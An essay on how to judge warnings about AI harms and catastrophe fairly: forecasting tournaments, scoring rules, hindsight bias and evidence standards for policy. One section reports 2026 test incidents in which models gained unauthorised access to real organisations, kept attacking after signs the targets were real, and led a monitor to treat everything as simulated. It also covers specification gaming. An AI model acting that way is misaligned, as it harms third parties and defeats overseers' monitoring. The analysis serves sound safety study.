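| AI solves one of several famous mathematical problems | 10% / 20% | 20% / 23.8% | 0.12% / 0.1% |
| American economic growth averages at least 4% a year from 2023 | 25% / 10% | 25% / 25% | 0.1% / 0.1% |

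For each group, the most informative question due to be settled by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. This is reasonable if those people would change their minds only because of good evidence, but it leaves open what that evidence would be. It also doesn't help the other group much, since the median sceptic wouldn't change their view at all if the safety researchers became less worried.

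### The best shared indicator

The indicator in the first row would bring the two groups closest together. It is whether METR, which tests AI for dangerous abilities, or a similar group will conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models have all three abilities. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would reduce the gap between a typical pair of participants' estimates from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by about 5%.

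Most of this expected agreement comes from the possibility that evaluators find nothing. The typical pair would then be 19.2 points apart, because the worried participant would become less worried. If evaluators found the abilities, the pair would be 30.3 points apart, because the worried participant would become much more worried while the sceptic would hardly change their view.

The median sceptic said the discovery would raise their estimate of the chance of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%, which implies a likelihood ratio of about 10. The median worried participant would stay at 25%. Some in that group said the discovery would worry them more because dangerous AI would be closer, while others said it would reassure them because evaluators would have caught the danger in time. People who want to use an indicator therefore have to agree in advance on both its wording and what it would indicate.

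The study also found more agreement about the distant future. The median worried participant gave a 40% chance that AI would cause extinction, a huge fall in population or widespread misery within the next thousand years, and the median sceptic gave 30%. Many sceptics expected slow change. The sceptics' median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, compared with 2045 for the worried group. Uneventful years before 2100 can help decide between these timetables, but they are much weaker evidence about whether AI is dangerous in the long run.

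### A question that has probably resolved

Most of the questions will stay open until about 2030, but the one about mathematics seems to be settled. That question was whether AI would be responsible for solving the Collatz conjecture or an unsolved problem from either David Hilbert's 1900 list or the Millennium Prize list. The Riemann hypothesis is on both lists, so the proof by Claude and Levent Alpöge in November 2026 almost certainly qualifies. Formally, a panel of researchers at Open Philanthropy has to agree that the key pieces came from prompting an AI system.

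The sceptics had given this a 20% chance and the worried group 10%, so the result favours the sceptics' forecast by two to one. This is weak evidence about their judgement, especially since participants spent no more than ten minutes on the question. The forecasts do show that people who worry about AI don't always expect faster progress.

The result should barely change either group's view of catastrophe, judging by what they said in 2023. The median sceptic's estimate would rise from 0.10% to 0.12%. The worried group would, if anything, become slightly less worried. Both groups already expected very capable AI this century and disagreed mainly about what would happen once it arrived.

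Another question, which may be partly resolved, is whether a developer would try to disable or destroy one of its own expensive AI systems after the system sought power, for example by launching cyberattacks on its own initiative. Models attacked real organisations in 2026, but this happened during exercises in which testers had asked them to hack something. Ending a test also isn't the same as trying to destroy the model.

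### The evidence before 2026

*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (Hadshar, 2023) provides a baseline for judging those attacks. It reports strong evidence of *specification gaming*, in which a system satisfies the letter of its goal but not the intention behind it. In one case, OpenAI rewarded an AI for hitting targets in a boat-racing game. The AI drove in circles instead of finishing the race because this earned more points, even though it repeatedly crashed and caught fire.

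Specification gaming has also harmed people. An American healthcare algorithm used the cost of patients' treatment to measure how sick they were. Hospitals and insurers had spent less on Black patients, who had unequal access to care, so the algorithm rated them as healthier than they were. This was both discrimination, as AI ethics researchers would call it, and a badly specified goal, as AI safety researchers would call it.

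The evidence was weaker for *goal misgeneralisation*, in which a system learns a goal that matches the intended one in training but differs from it later. Hadshar found examples only in demonstrations, none of them harmful. There were no convincing real-world examples of AI seeking power against its makers' intentions. That might have been because AI systems don't tend to seek power, or because the systems of 2023 weren't capable or persistent enough to do so. If the second explanation is right, the lack of examples was only weak evidence of safety.

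Hadshar concluded that it was hard to be very confident either that this kind of AI posed a large existential risk or that it posed none. The review drew on interviews with six researchers who all worked on existential risk. A panel that included sceptics might have judged the theoretical arguments less favourably.

### What happened in the 2026 tests

In July 2026 Anthropic reported three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Testers had set the models a hacking exercise against a fictional target and told them they had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up gave them access. By September Anthropic had searched about 481 million records of its models' activity and found a fourth incident, but no others as serious.

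On 4 August, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed an incident in its own tests. According to its *Incident Report*, models took sustained action against real people and organisations without permission. eSecurity Planet's *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions* reports 19 such actions in 10 of 122 test runs, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by an OpenAI model. None caused real-world harm. AISI had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off some safeguards.

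How common the behaviour looks depends on what one counts. Anthropic's three original incidents came from a review of 141,006 test runs, or about one incident in 47,000 runs. AISI's figure is about one run in 12. When Anthropic recreated the situation that had led to one of its incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Most of the 141,006 runs probably gave the model little reason or opportunity to attack anyone outside the test, so the lowest figure is weak evidence of how it behaves when it has both.

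### Predicted failures or ordinary faults

On one reading, the incidents confirm failures that safety researchers had predicted. Anthropic first described its three incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept saying they were in a simulation. In September it withdrew that explanation, and it now attributes the behaviour to recklessness and biased reasoning, meaning the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing.

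The strongest evidence for this reading comes from Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5, which varied the information the model had. Mythos 5 still attacked when Anthropic made it clearer that its surroundings were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies shown the same evidence without the earlier context were much more likely to recognise a real system. A simple misunderstanding about whether the target was real doesn't explain these results. AISI was less sure about its own incident. In August, its researchers didn't yet know when the model had understood that its actions were real, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

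Anthropic's pre-release tests hadn't revealed misalignment this severe. One of its newer monitoring systems would also have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. Both failures are directly relevant to the claim that engineers won't find dangerous faults in time.

On the other reading, these were ordinary faults that engineers can correct. People had told the models to hack, removed the safeguards and set up the tests badly. Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos had called the earlier OpenAI escape "more of a containment story than an attacker story", and in *When AI doesn’t know the target is real* he draws the same lesson from Anthropic's incidents. Analysts quoted in Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* also stressed that the attacks wouldn't have happened without prompting.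 Cyber Daily reports that AISI admitted a mistake had left its tasks with no apparent solution, which pushed the models towards more extreme behaviour.

Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence, no coordination between models and no goal beyond the assigned exercise. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when it had signs that nobody had authorised the attack. Safeguards in Anthropic's released products would have blocked the three incidents the company studied in depth. It has also tightened its monitoring and its rules for outside testers, as part of the work it describes in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

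Compared with Hadshar's baseline, the incidents add much more evidence for some claims than for others:

| Claim | Evidence in 2023 | What the 2026 incidents add |
|---|---|---|
| AI pursues the letter of a task against its makers' intentions | Strong, mostly from games and experiments | Serious cases involving real organisations |
| AI learns a different goal from the one its makers intended | Weak, from demonstrations only | Little, since the models kept working on the set exercise |
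| AI seeks power that its makers didn't intend it to have | No convincing real-world example | Models gained access without permission, but only to complete the exercise |

### The likelihood ratios

One hypothesis is that current training leaves serious faults that developers can't reliably find or remove. Its rival is that the faults are ordinary and correctable. Someone who thinks the incidents confirm the predictions might say they had an 80% chance of happening if the faults are serious and a 20% chance if they are ordinary, which gives a likelihood ratio of 4. Someone who blames the test conditions might put the chances at 80% and 70%, because almost any capable model would have misbehaved in those tests. That gives a ratio of only about 1.1. The percentages are illustrative, but they show that the two sides disagree about how likely the incidents were if the faults are ordinary. The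 strength of the evidence in the dispute over "alien drives" also depends on what the rival explanation predicts.

The effect on the probability of catastrophe is smaller, because a serious fault may not lead to one. Suppose someone starts with a 50% chance that the faults are serious, a 10% chance of catastrophe if they are, and no chance if they aren't. The probability of catastrophe is then 5%. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4 raises it to 8%, and evidence with a ratio of 1.1 raises it to about 5.2%.

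The 2023 study provides a rough check, because its participants said how they would react before anyone knew the outcome. If a developer tried to shut down an AI that had sought power, the median sceptic would raise their estimate of catastrophe from 0.1% to 0.2%, which doubles the odds, while the median worried participant would go from 25% to 30%, which multiplies the odds by about 1.3. The 2026 incidents fall short of that event, so by these standards neither group should change its estimate much.

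A ratio of about 2 in favour of serious faults seems reasonable. It is hardly surprising on either hypothesis that a model attacked something when testers told it to hack. The fact that it carried on after learning more about its target is harder to explain as a mistake in the set-up. But the ratio applies to careless pursuit of a task. The incidents give much less support to the idea that AI systems have secret aims, because a system plotting against its makers would have had reason to hide what it did, and Anthropic found no sign of concealment.

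The behaviour of newer models could count for or against a catastrophe claim, but it is hard to interpret. In Anthropic's recreation, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took the most harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with 80% for Mythos 5. The newer models did so only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, which was true in the recreation. They would probably hold back from real targets if they judge the evidence fairly, but not if they tend to conclude that their surroundings are simulated whatever the evidence, as Mythos 5 did.

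## How unequal resolution distorts comparisons of the two communities

The 2026 incidents settled so little that catastrophe claims are still unresolved. An example with two imaginary groups shows how this affects a comparison of track records.

Suppose each group made 20 claims in 2021. The harm group's claims are open-ended, and a confirming example turns up within five years for 95% of such claims. The catastrophe group warned of 20 unrelated disasters, each with a 10% chance of happening before 2100 and none bad enough to kill everyone. The groups are equally skilled, since each knows the base rate for its own kind of claim and nothing more.

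By 2026, about 19 of the harm group's claims have come true and one has no example yet. None of the predicted disasters has happened. A simple count of hits therefore favours the harm group by about 19 to 0.

With a base rate of 95%, a group with no special insight would be expected to get 19 of 20 claims right, so the harm group's 19 hits show no skill. Even 20 hits would have been unremarkable, because such a group has a 36% chance of getting all 20 right (0.95^20). The catastrophe group has shown no skill either, because none of its claims has resolved.

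Meteorologists learned to make this correction in 1884, after John Finley of the US Army published 2,803 forecasts of whether a tornado would strike a district. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, reports that 96.6% of them were correct. Two months later G. K. Gilbert pointed out that someone who always forecast "no tornado" would have scored 98.2%. Gilbert also calculated that if Finley had made his 100 tornado forecasts at random, he would have caught about two of the 51 tornadoes that occurred. Finley caught 28, which showed skill that could not be seen from the percentage of correct forecasts.

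### Measuring surprise in bits

A hit deserves more credit when it was less likely. One way to measure this is in *bits*, where each halving of the probability adds one bit of surprise. A fair coin landing heads carries 1 bit, and two heads in a row carry 2. In general, an event with probability *p* carries log₂(1/*p*) bits.

An event with a 95% chance therefore carries 0.07 bits, and one with a 10% chance carries 3.3 bits. A forecaster who was practically certain of each would get that much credit for being right, so one correct forecast of the less likely event counts as much as about 45 correct forecasts of the more likely kind.

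Forecasters who were less than certain get less credit. If a forecaster gave probability *q* to what happened, and its base-rate probability was *b*, the credit is log₂(*q*/*b*) bits. The harm group gets no credit if it gave each claim 95%, because that is the base rate. If it gave each claim 99%, it gains 0.06 bits for each of the 19 claims that came true within five years but loses 2.3 bits for the one that didn't. Its total is about −1.2 bits, so it would have done better by stating the base rate.

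### Why scoring rules need an outcome

A *proper scoring rule* is a score that rewards forecasters for stating the probability they believe, as Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues explain in *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015). The measure in bits is one example. Another is the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who believes a disaster has a 10% chance can expect a Brier score of 0.09 by saying 10%, 0.10 by saying 0%, and 0.13 by saying 30%.

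Both rules need an outcome, so neither can score a forecast of disaster by 2100 until the disaster happens or the deadline passes. They also fail when the disaster would kill everyone, because forecasters receive a score only if they survive, which favours whoever said 0%. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, illustrates the same problem with an expert who estimates a firm's risk of bankruptcy but is paid only if the firm survives.

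Lehmann reviews more than 25 methods for rewarding honesty when nobody can check the answers. Most of the methods compare people's answers with each other. The simplest of these can discourage people from sharing what they know. Someone who recognises an Iberian lynx in a picture, but expects others to write "lynx", will earn more by writing "lynx" too. Some more sophisticated methods have done well in experiments, but Lehmann finds the evidence sparse and weak overall and doesn't yet recommend using them.

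The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament used a related method, asking participants to predict each other's forecasts. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that the 20% of superforecasters who did this best put the chance of human extinction by 2100, from any cause, at 0.4%, while the worst 20% put it at 7%. Among experts the figures were 1.1% and 32%. Perhaps the people who best understood the opposing arguments found extinction less likely. But people tend to assume that others agree with them, so anyone with a typical opinion would have predicted the others' forecasts well without understanding their arguments.

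### Misreading pending claims

The first distortion is to read "pending" as "wrong", which in the example turns the catastrophe group's empty record into 20 failures. Even if all the group's probabilities were right, we would expect only about two of the disasters to have happened by 2100, and there would be a 12% chance that none had. Tichy (2023), in *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma*, would judge such a group fairly by collecting all the forecasts that gave a 10% chance and checking whether about 10% of those events happened.

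Leaving out the pending claims creates the opposite error. Before the deadline, a disaster claim can resolve only as true. If one of the 20 disasters happens by 2060, the catastrophe group will have a record of one out of one.

Lerch and colleagues simulated what happens when people judge forecasters only after extreme events. They compared the best possible forecaster with an "extremist" who always predicted a value 2.5 units higher. Across 10,000 outcomes, the extremist's average error was about four times as large (2.51 against 0.64). But on the highest 5% of outcomes, the extremist did better (1.16 against 1.35). Open-ended harm claims benefit from this kind of selection.

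### Lending credit to harder claims

People often treat a group's success with easy predictions as a reason to believe its harder claims. The article that thdr shared in June 2026 said that five warnings about language models had "all come true", so the safe warning about bias lent credibility to the disputed one about understanding. On the safety side, some people treat correct forecasts of AI progress as evidence about extinction. Matthews avoids this mistake. In the tournament, short-term accuracy was almost uncorrelated with estimates of long-term risk.

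Gary Marcus writes in *A brief update* that events have "more than once" confirmed his December 2022 prediction of deaths by chatbot. Those deaths matter, but with so many people using chatbots, at least one was very likely. The prediction's success is therefore little evidence of whether he is right on harder questions, such as who will win elections.

### Rewarding vague wording

*Combining Vagueness Detection with Deep Learning to Identify Fake News* (2021) points out that a vague sentence is more likely to be judged true than a precise one because it fits more possible situations. Suppose a forecaster makes 20 precise claims that each have a 20% chance of coming true, then replaces them with vague versions that each have a 95% chance. The expected number of hits rises from 4 to 19, although the forecaster has learned nothing.

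Vague wording also leaves more to the grader's judgment. The futurist Ray Kurzweil's admirers credit him with 86% accuracy, but the programmer Dan Luu checked the same predictions and put it at 7%. In *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, Luu applies similar scrutiny to Zitron, a prominent AI sceptic who called Meta "kind of a dying company" in November 2024. Meta's revenue rose 22% both that year and the next, but Luu notes that a defender could still say the company is dying and hasn't died yet.

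A failed catastrophe claim can also turn into a vague claim of harm. In 1971 the biologist Paul Ehrlich said he would take even money that England would not exist in 2000. Luu quotes his later defence of the forecast: "They're having all kinds of problems, just like everybody else."

### Scoring a community as one forecaster

A community whose members disagree can claim a success whatever happens, because its supporters can later quote whoever was right. Some critics of AI say that chatbots are too unreliable to replace workers, while others say they are destroying jobs. Some safety researchers expect a sudden leap to superintelligence, while others expect a gradual climb.

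Suppose one member gives an event a 90% chance and another gives it 10%, when the base rate is 50%. If the event happens, the first member scores 0.85 bits relative to the base rate and the second scores −2.3. Their average is about −0.74 bits, so an outsider who picked one of them at random would do worse on average than by using the base rate, but quoting only the successful member hides this.

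### Dismissing specific findings along with vague ones

Some harm claims carry a real risk of being wrong, and readers who dismiss all harm claims because most are easy to confirm would be unfair to the people who took that risk. Suppose one of the harm group's 20 claims had only a 10% chance of being true, the group was practically certain of all 20, and all 20 came true. The group would earn 4.7 bits, 3.3 of them from that single claim, so dismissing the whole list would discard most of the evidence of the group's skill.

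A broad summary can also remove the details that make a real finding valuable. Describing *Gender Shades* as showing that "algorithms are biased", for example, leaves out how large the accuracy gap was and which products had it.

### Claims that people denied at the time

The strongest objection to this way of scoring is that the base rate may come from hindsight. Most experts may once have rejected a claim that looks 95% likely today. The base rate for a claim should therefore be what informed people expected when it was made.

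The result would be very different if informed people in 2021 had given each of the harm group's claims only a 50% chance. If the claims were independent, the chance of at least 19 coming true would then be about 1 in 50,000. A group that had given each claim a 95% chance would earn about 14 bits instead of zero.

People are often bad at remembering how uncertain things used to look, a tendency called *hindsight bias*. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003, a reprint of a 1975 paper) describes the classic experiments. Participants read short accounts of unfamiliar events, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and estimated the probability of each of four possible outcomes. Some were told that a particular outcome had happened. On average, they gave that outcome a probability 10.8 percentage points higher than participants who were told no outcome.

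Warning people didn't help much. When Fischhoff asked participants to answer as if they didn't know the outcome, the difference was still 9.2 points. When he asked them to guess what uninformed students had answered, it was 8.7. Anybody who tries to judge today what experts expected in 2021 faces that last task.

In Fischhoff's experiments, telling people that an outcome had happened roughly doubled the odds they gave it. Doubling the odds of a 10% event raises its probability to about 18%, which would cut the credit for a confident, correct prediction from 3.3 bits to 2.5.

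Later evidence is mixed. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* lists one successful replication, with 890 participants, and two failures. In *Older and younger adults’ hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, people remembered their expectations as closer to the outcome than they had been, but rated the outcome as less foreseeable and less inevitable than before. Hindsight can therefore distort a base rate, but no standard correction will fix it.

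The objection also only helps claims that informed people seriously doubted, including the safety community's early forecasts of rapid progress. It doesn't help the claim that AI would harm at least one person by 2026, which nearly all specialists would presumably have accepted in 2021.

### How to recover what people expected

The best evidence is a probability that somebody recorded before the outcome. For example, the tournament's superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold-level result at the Mathematical Olympiad, so a confident prediction of that result scored 5.4 bits better than their forecast. Because few warnings about bias or surveillance have comparable figures, researchers would have to use other records, such as surveys, peer reviews and internal company emails.

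Risi and Sharma, with three colleagues, used such records to study nearly two million American diplomatic cables from the 1970s. They estimated how important each cable had seemed from how its author marked it, for example as secret or for senior officials, and then checked which cables historians later chose for the official record. The cables that had seemed most important were only about four percentage points more likely to be chosen than those that had seemed least important. This is a good reason to judge what seemed important at the time from what people wrote then, instead of from what later proved important.

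Researchers can also misread records. Kahn reported that Google asked Gebru to withdraw her paper, but that request doesn't show that managers thought the warnings were false. A company may try to suppress a claim because it expects the claim to be true. Researchers can guard against choosing records that suit them by writing down their estimate before they search. *Predicting The Past* (2026) recommends something similar to historians, who can treat their interpretations as predictions and test them against new archival discoveries.

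Language models trained only on old text might eventually help compare the two communities. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained a model on writing published up to that year, then measured, in bits, how improbable descriptions of 2,344 historical events were under the model. Descriptions of events after 1913 were more improbable, whereas an ordinary modern model showed little change over time. Researchers could ask a similar model with a 2020 cutoff about warnings people made that year.

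Using such a model would be safer than telling a current one to forget what happened next. Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026), in *Reading or Remembering?*, cite a finding that this instruction leaves a 52% gap between a model's answers and true ignorance. They also tested models with yearly cutoffs and found that some did better than chance on economic outcomes they couldn't have known, apparently because of associations with particular dates and periods. A model's surprise at an event can also depend on the wording, and its training text includes far more than the opinions of informed specialists. For now, its answers would be a rough check on the written record.

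Informed people will usually have disagreed, so the credit for a correct prediction depends on whose opinion sets the base rate. Suppose half the specialists gave a claim a 90% chance and half gave it 20%. Using the average of 55%, a confident prediction that came true scores 0.86 bits. The score would be 2.3 bits using only the doubters' estimate and 0.15 using only the believers'.

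## What fair standards of evidence would ask of both kinds of claim

Governments have to make decisions while most warnings about AI have yet to be confirmed or refuted, whereas historians can take years to work out what informed people expected in 2021. A minister who hears a warning should ask how likely it is to be right, and how likely it would have to be to justify a response. That threshold depends on the downsides of responding and how bad it would be to do nothing.

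People often confuse how likely a disaster is with how large a chance of it a society should accept. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called her views techno-optimistic because she saw only a 15% chance of doom from AI. Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, say that this bewildered experts, and they consider the figure about a thousand times too high for the label. Two people could agree on Khan's estimate and still disagree completely about what to do, because they differ on how much risk is acceptable.

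Opponents of regulation make a similar leap when they say only that the evidence is missing. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes members of Congress who opposed a California safety bill because there was "little scientific evidence" that advanced models would cause mass casualties. It also quotes Jacob Helberg, a technology adviser at Stanford, who said there hadn't been "massive evidence" of discrimination by AI and called action against it a solution in search of a problem. Even if both were right about the evidence, their conclusions wouldn't follow without a standard for how much evidence a law needs.

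### Seven things a claim should state

To make either a diffuse-harm claim or a catastrophe claim testable, a speaker should state the outcome, the population, the size of the harm, the comparison, the deadline, the probability, and what would count as evidence against the claim.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of evidence for governments, makes a claim of each kind. It says that people misuse AI to produce content for scams, fraud and blackmail, and to make sexual images of people without their consent, but acknowledges that data on how common this is remain limited. It also describes *loss of control*, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. It judges that AI systems at the time of writing couldn't do this but were improving in relevant abilities.

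Here is one way to rewrite the claims about scams and loss of control. The sizes and probabilities are invented, and anyone making such claims would have to supply their own.

| | Scams | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Someone loses money to a scam | An AI system keeps running for 30 days after its developer and a government try to stop it, and kills people |
| Population | Adults in Britain | People anywhere |
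| Size | At least 10% more victims | At least a million deaths |
| Comparison | The number of victims if criminals had no generative AI | The number of deaths if the system had never run |
| Deadline | End of 2027 | End of 2035 |
| Probability | 60% | 2% |
| What would count against it | Survey data that put the increase below 10% | No such event by the deadline; before then, models repeatedly passing up good chances to avoid shutdown |

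The comparison is the hardest part of the claim about scams, because nobody can observe a Britain without generative AI. Researchers could estimate the figure for that Britain from the earlier trend and from frauds that AI does little to help, such as stealing a bank card. Their estimates might easily differ by more than 10%, so the speaker should say in advance whose estimate will count.

For loss of control, the last row is the hardest to fill in. As with Hubinger's estimate, reaching the deadline safely would barely count against a 2% forecast, so the row includes an early indicator. The speaker should also say how far the estimate would fall if models passed up the chances described there, because "I would be somewhat reassured" is too vague. A fall from 2% to 0.5% would mean that such restraint is about four times as likely if no disaster is coming as if one is.

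### What the rewritten claims leave out

Suppose a million British adults would have lost money to scams in 2027 anyway, and AI adds 90,000 victims. The rewritten claim would then be false, even though 90,000 more people had lost money. A charity that helps them would be right to complain if a newspaper reported that fears about AI scams had proved unfounded. Under the claim, losing £20 also counts the same as losing a pension, and the claim doesn't cover blackmail, sexual images or anyone outside Britain. An advocate could write separate claims about all of these, but each would need its own data.

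The catastrophe claim loses a more central part of its meaning. "No clear path to regaining control" has become 30 days of failed attempts to regain it, so the claim would be false if governments and companies gradually handed their decisions to AI and never tried to take them back. It would also be false if an AI took control without killing anybody.

Survivors could confirm a disaster that killed a million people, but such a disaster is not extinction. Arguing from one to the other requires an estimate of how likely the disaster is to lead to extinction. If that likelihood is 10%, the 2% forecast for the disaster implies a 0.2% chance of extinction by this route. A critic can then dispute the 10% while accepting the 2%.

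This standard is for claims that people want to cite as proof of their foresight or as grounds for a costly law. Other warnings don't have to meet it. For example, "Criminals are using cloned voices" is useful to a bank even without a number.

### How the cost of a mistake changes the evidence needed

In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists can't avoid value judgements. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so somebody has to decide when it is strong enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. In Rudner's example, we should demand much stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the danger of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one *inductive risk*.

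Richard Jeffrey, another philosopher, replied that scientists needn't accept or reject anything, because they can report a probability and let other people decide what to do. This is a good reason to keep estimating a probability separate from deciding how to act on it, but Heather Douglas showed in 2000 that the separation is never complete. She discussed studies of whether dioxin, an industrial pollutant, causes cancer in rats. Pathologists who looked at the same slides of rat liver disagreed about which ones showed tumours. Counting doubtful cases as tumours tends to overstate the danger, and leaving them out tends to understate it, so the pathologist's choice affects the probability that officials receive.

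AI researchers have to classify ambiguous cases. When a model copies a file out of its test environment, an evaluator has to record this as either an attempted escape or a bug. An auditor has to decide whether an ambiguous rejection counts as discrimination. Both can publish the doubtful cases and show how the result changes if they count them differently.

Suppose a precaution costs *C*, prevents a loss of *B* if the warning is true, and achieves nothing if it is false. If the warning has probability *p*, the precaution is worth taking when *p* × *B* is greater than *C*, which means *p* must be greater than *C*/*B*.

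A hypothetical employer thinks there is a 30% chance that a hiring tool is biased, and that a biased tool would do £200,000 of harm to applicants. An audit that would prevent the harm costs £20,000, so it is worthwhile if the chance of bias is above 10%. Scrapping the tool would also prevent the harm but costs £150,000, so it is worthwhile only if the chance is above 75%. The employer has enough evidence to justify the audit but not to scrap the tool, because the strength of evidence needed depends on the action being considered.

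The idea of *precaution* applies similar reasoning to dangers that scientists don't yet understand well. In the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments agreed that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. Some people favour a stricter version, under which nobody may use a new technology until its makers prove it safe.

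### Whether large enough stakes justify anything

Under this formula, the probability needed to justify a precaution shrinks towards zero as the possible loss grows. Someone who values a loss at £1,000 trillion should be willing to spend up to £1 billion to remove a one-in-a-million chance of it. Counting all the people who might ever live makes the loss from extinction larger still. Kapoor and Narayanan compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal hell makes it rational to believe in God. The same problem arises with diffuse harms, since an advocate can multiply a trivial loss of privacy by several billion users.

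One response, ignoring any risk below some cut-off such as 1 in 10,000, overlooks how small risks add up. A thousand independent risks of exactly that size give a 9.5% chance of at least one disaster. A cut-off would also let people dismiss a serious danger by dividing it into enough separate scenarios.

A better response is that the formula assumes the precaution works. Suppose a country considers halting AI development. The halt might lower the chance of extinction by one in a million if rivals follow, but it might just as plausibly raise the chance by the same amount if less careful rivals take the lead. If the two possibilities are equally likely, they cancel out, however terrible extinction would be. At very small probabilities, people can rarely tell which effect is larger. Even when the stakes are huge, we therefore still need evidence that a measure reduces the danger on balance.

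This response still allows acting on some small risks. Astronomers can estimate how often large asteroids hit the Earth by extrapolating from thousands of small impacts, and it is hard to see how watching the sky could make an impact more likely. So paying for telescopes is sensible even though the yearly risk is tiny.

The strict version of precaution fails for a related reason. Releasing a medical AI might kill some patients and banning it might kill others, so a rule against any action that nobody has proved safe forbids both. The Rio version avoids this problem because it covers only cost-effective measures.

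### Evidence-based policy and the charge of delay

Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024) that the risks behind any "highly committal policy" should meet a high standard of evidence. This follows from the formula if such policies are expensive. In 2025 Bommasani and colleagues proposed that governments gather evidence by encouraging testing before release, making companies disclose more about their safety practices, monitoring the effects of AI in use, and protecting outside researchers from bans and lawsuits. They also suggest agreeing in advance which evidence would lead to which policy. People who disagree about whether the evidence will ever appear could still support such an agreement.

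Casper and colleagues warn that companies can use calls for more evidence to delay regulation. In 1965 a cancer doctor told Congress to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence", and a sceptic argued much the same against climate policy in 1990. Casper and colleagues also point out that five of the 17 people behind the 2024 article had company affiliations that it didn't list. That is a fair complaint, but it doesn't make the article's argument wrong. The 2025 article does disclose company ties, and it also warns about tobacco and oil companies exploiting uncertainty.

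The more important objection is that the available evidence is a biased sample, partly because companies choose what to reveal. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some users, and Microsoft never published a report explaining why. Researchers also find some harms much more easily than others. They can quickly test whether a model insults an ethnic group, but it takes more work to detect that the model describes members of that group in subtly different words.

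A new kind of disaster has no record until it first happens. The space shuttle Challenger flew successfully nine times before it exploded in 1986. If each flight had carried a 1 in 10 chance of disaster, nine successes would have had a 39% chance. At 1 in 100, they would have had a 91% chance. The nine successes were only about 2.4 times as likely at the lower risk, so they were weak evidence that a tenth flight would be safe.

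Casper and colleagues propose treating two kinds of regulation differently. *Substantive regulation* limits what developers may do with AI, for example by banning a use. *Process regulation* limits how they work, for example by making them register powerful models, assess risks or report incidents. They argue that scientific ignorance can be a reason to postpone a ban, but is a reason to adopt a reporting rule now, because the rule will reduce that ignorance.

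This distinction removes much of the disagreement, since Bommasani and colleagues want many of the same measures. Bommasani, Casper and Kapoor all helped write the 2026 safety report, and Narayanan was one of its senior advisers. The report describes an *evidence dilemma* in which policymakers who act too early may entrench rules that don't work, while those who wait for conclusive data leave society exposed. It makes no policy recommendations, so it doesn't rank the two mistakes. Rules that impose little burden and produce evidence partly resolve the dilemma, but only if the evidence arrives before the harm.

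Such rules also have drawbacks. Casper and colleagues call the downside of requiring companies to register large models "practically negligible", which seems right, because an unnecessary registration only creates some extra paperwork. An independent risk assessment that delayed a useful medical product by six months would need a stronger justification.

### Harm beyond what existing tools allow

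Another proposal is to judge AI by its *marginal risk*, the harm it adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools. If 2 in 100 novices can complete some dangerous task with a search engine and 3 in 100 can do it with a chatbot, the chatbot's marginal risk is one percentage point. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, argues that governments should depart from existing regulation only once they understand the marginal risks.

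Marginal risk is another name for the comparison row of the table, and measuring it stops people from blaming AI for every scam. But the result depends on the starting point. If each new model makes some crime 5% easier than the last one did, no single release looks alarming, but after 20 releases the crime is about 2.7 times as easy. Comparing each model with a fixed starting point, such as the tools available in 2022, would reveal the increase.

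AI ethics researchers have reason to object to judging a system by its marginal risk when the starting point is unjust. A lending program may be no more biased than the bank staff it replaced, which gives it a marginal risk of zero, but an applicant who is denied a mortgage because of that bias still has grounds for complaint. The marginal figure helps a bank choose between the program and its staff, but it doesn't show that either treats applicants fairly.

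Counting only marginal risk, meaning the risk AI adds to what earlier tools already posed, makes very little difference for loss of control. No earlier tool could resist its owners' attempts to switch it off, so nearly all of the risk is marginal, and people still have to estimate its size.

### Policy without a probability of extinction

Kapoor and Narayanan think nobody can estimate the probability of extinction from AI well enough to guide policy. They consider three ways a forecaster might justify a probability. The first is to use past events, as insurers do with car accidents, but no past events resemble extinction by AI. The second is to use a model, but nobody has a model of technology and politics comparable to the physical model astronomers use for asteroid impacts. The third is personal judgement, which varied widely in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. A quarter of the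 AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, and a quarter put it at 0.25% or less.

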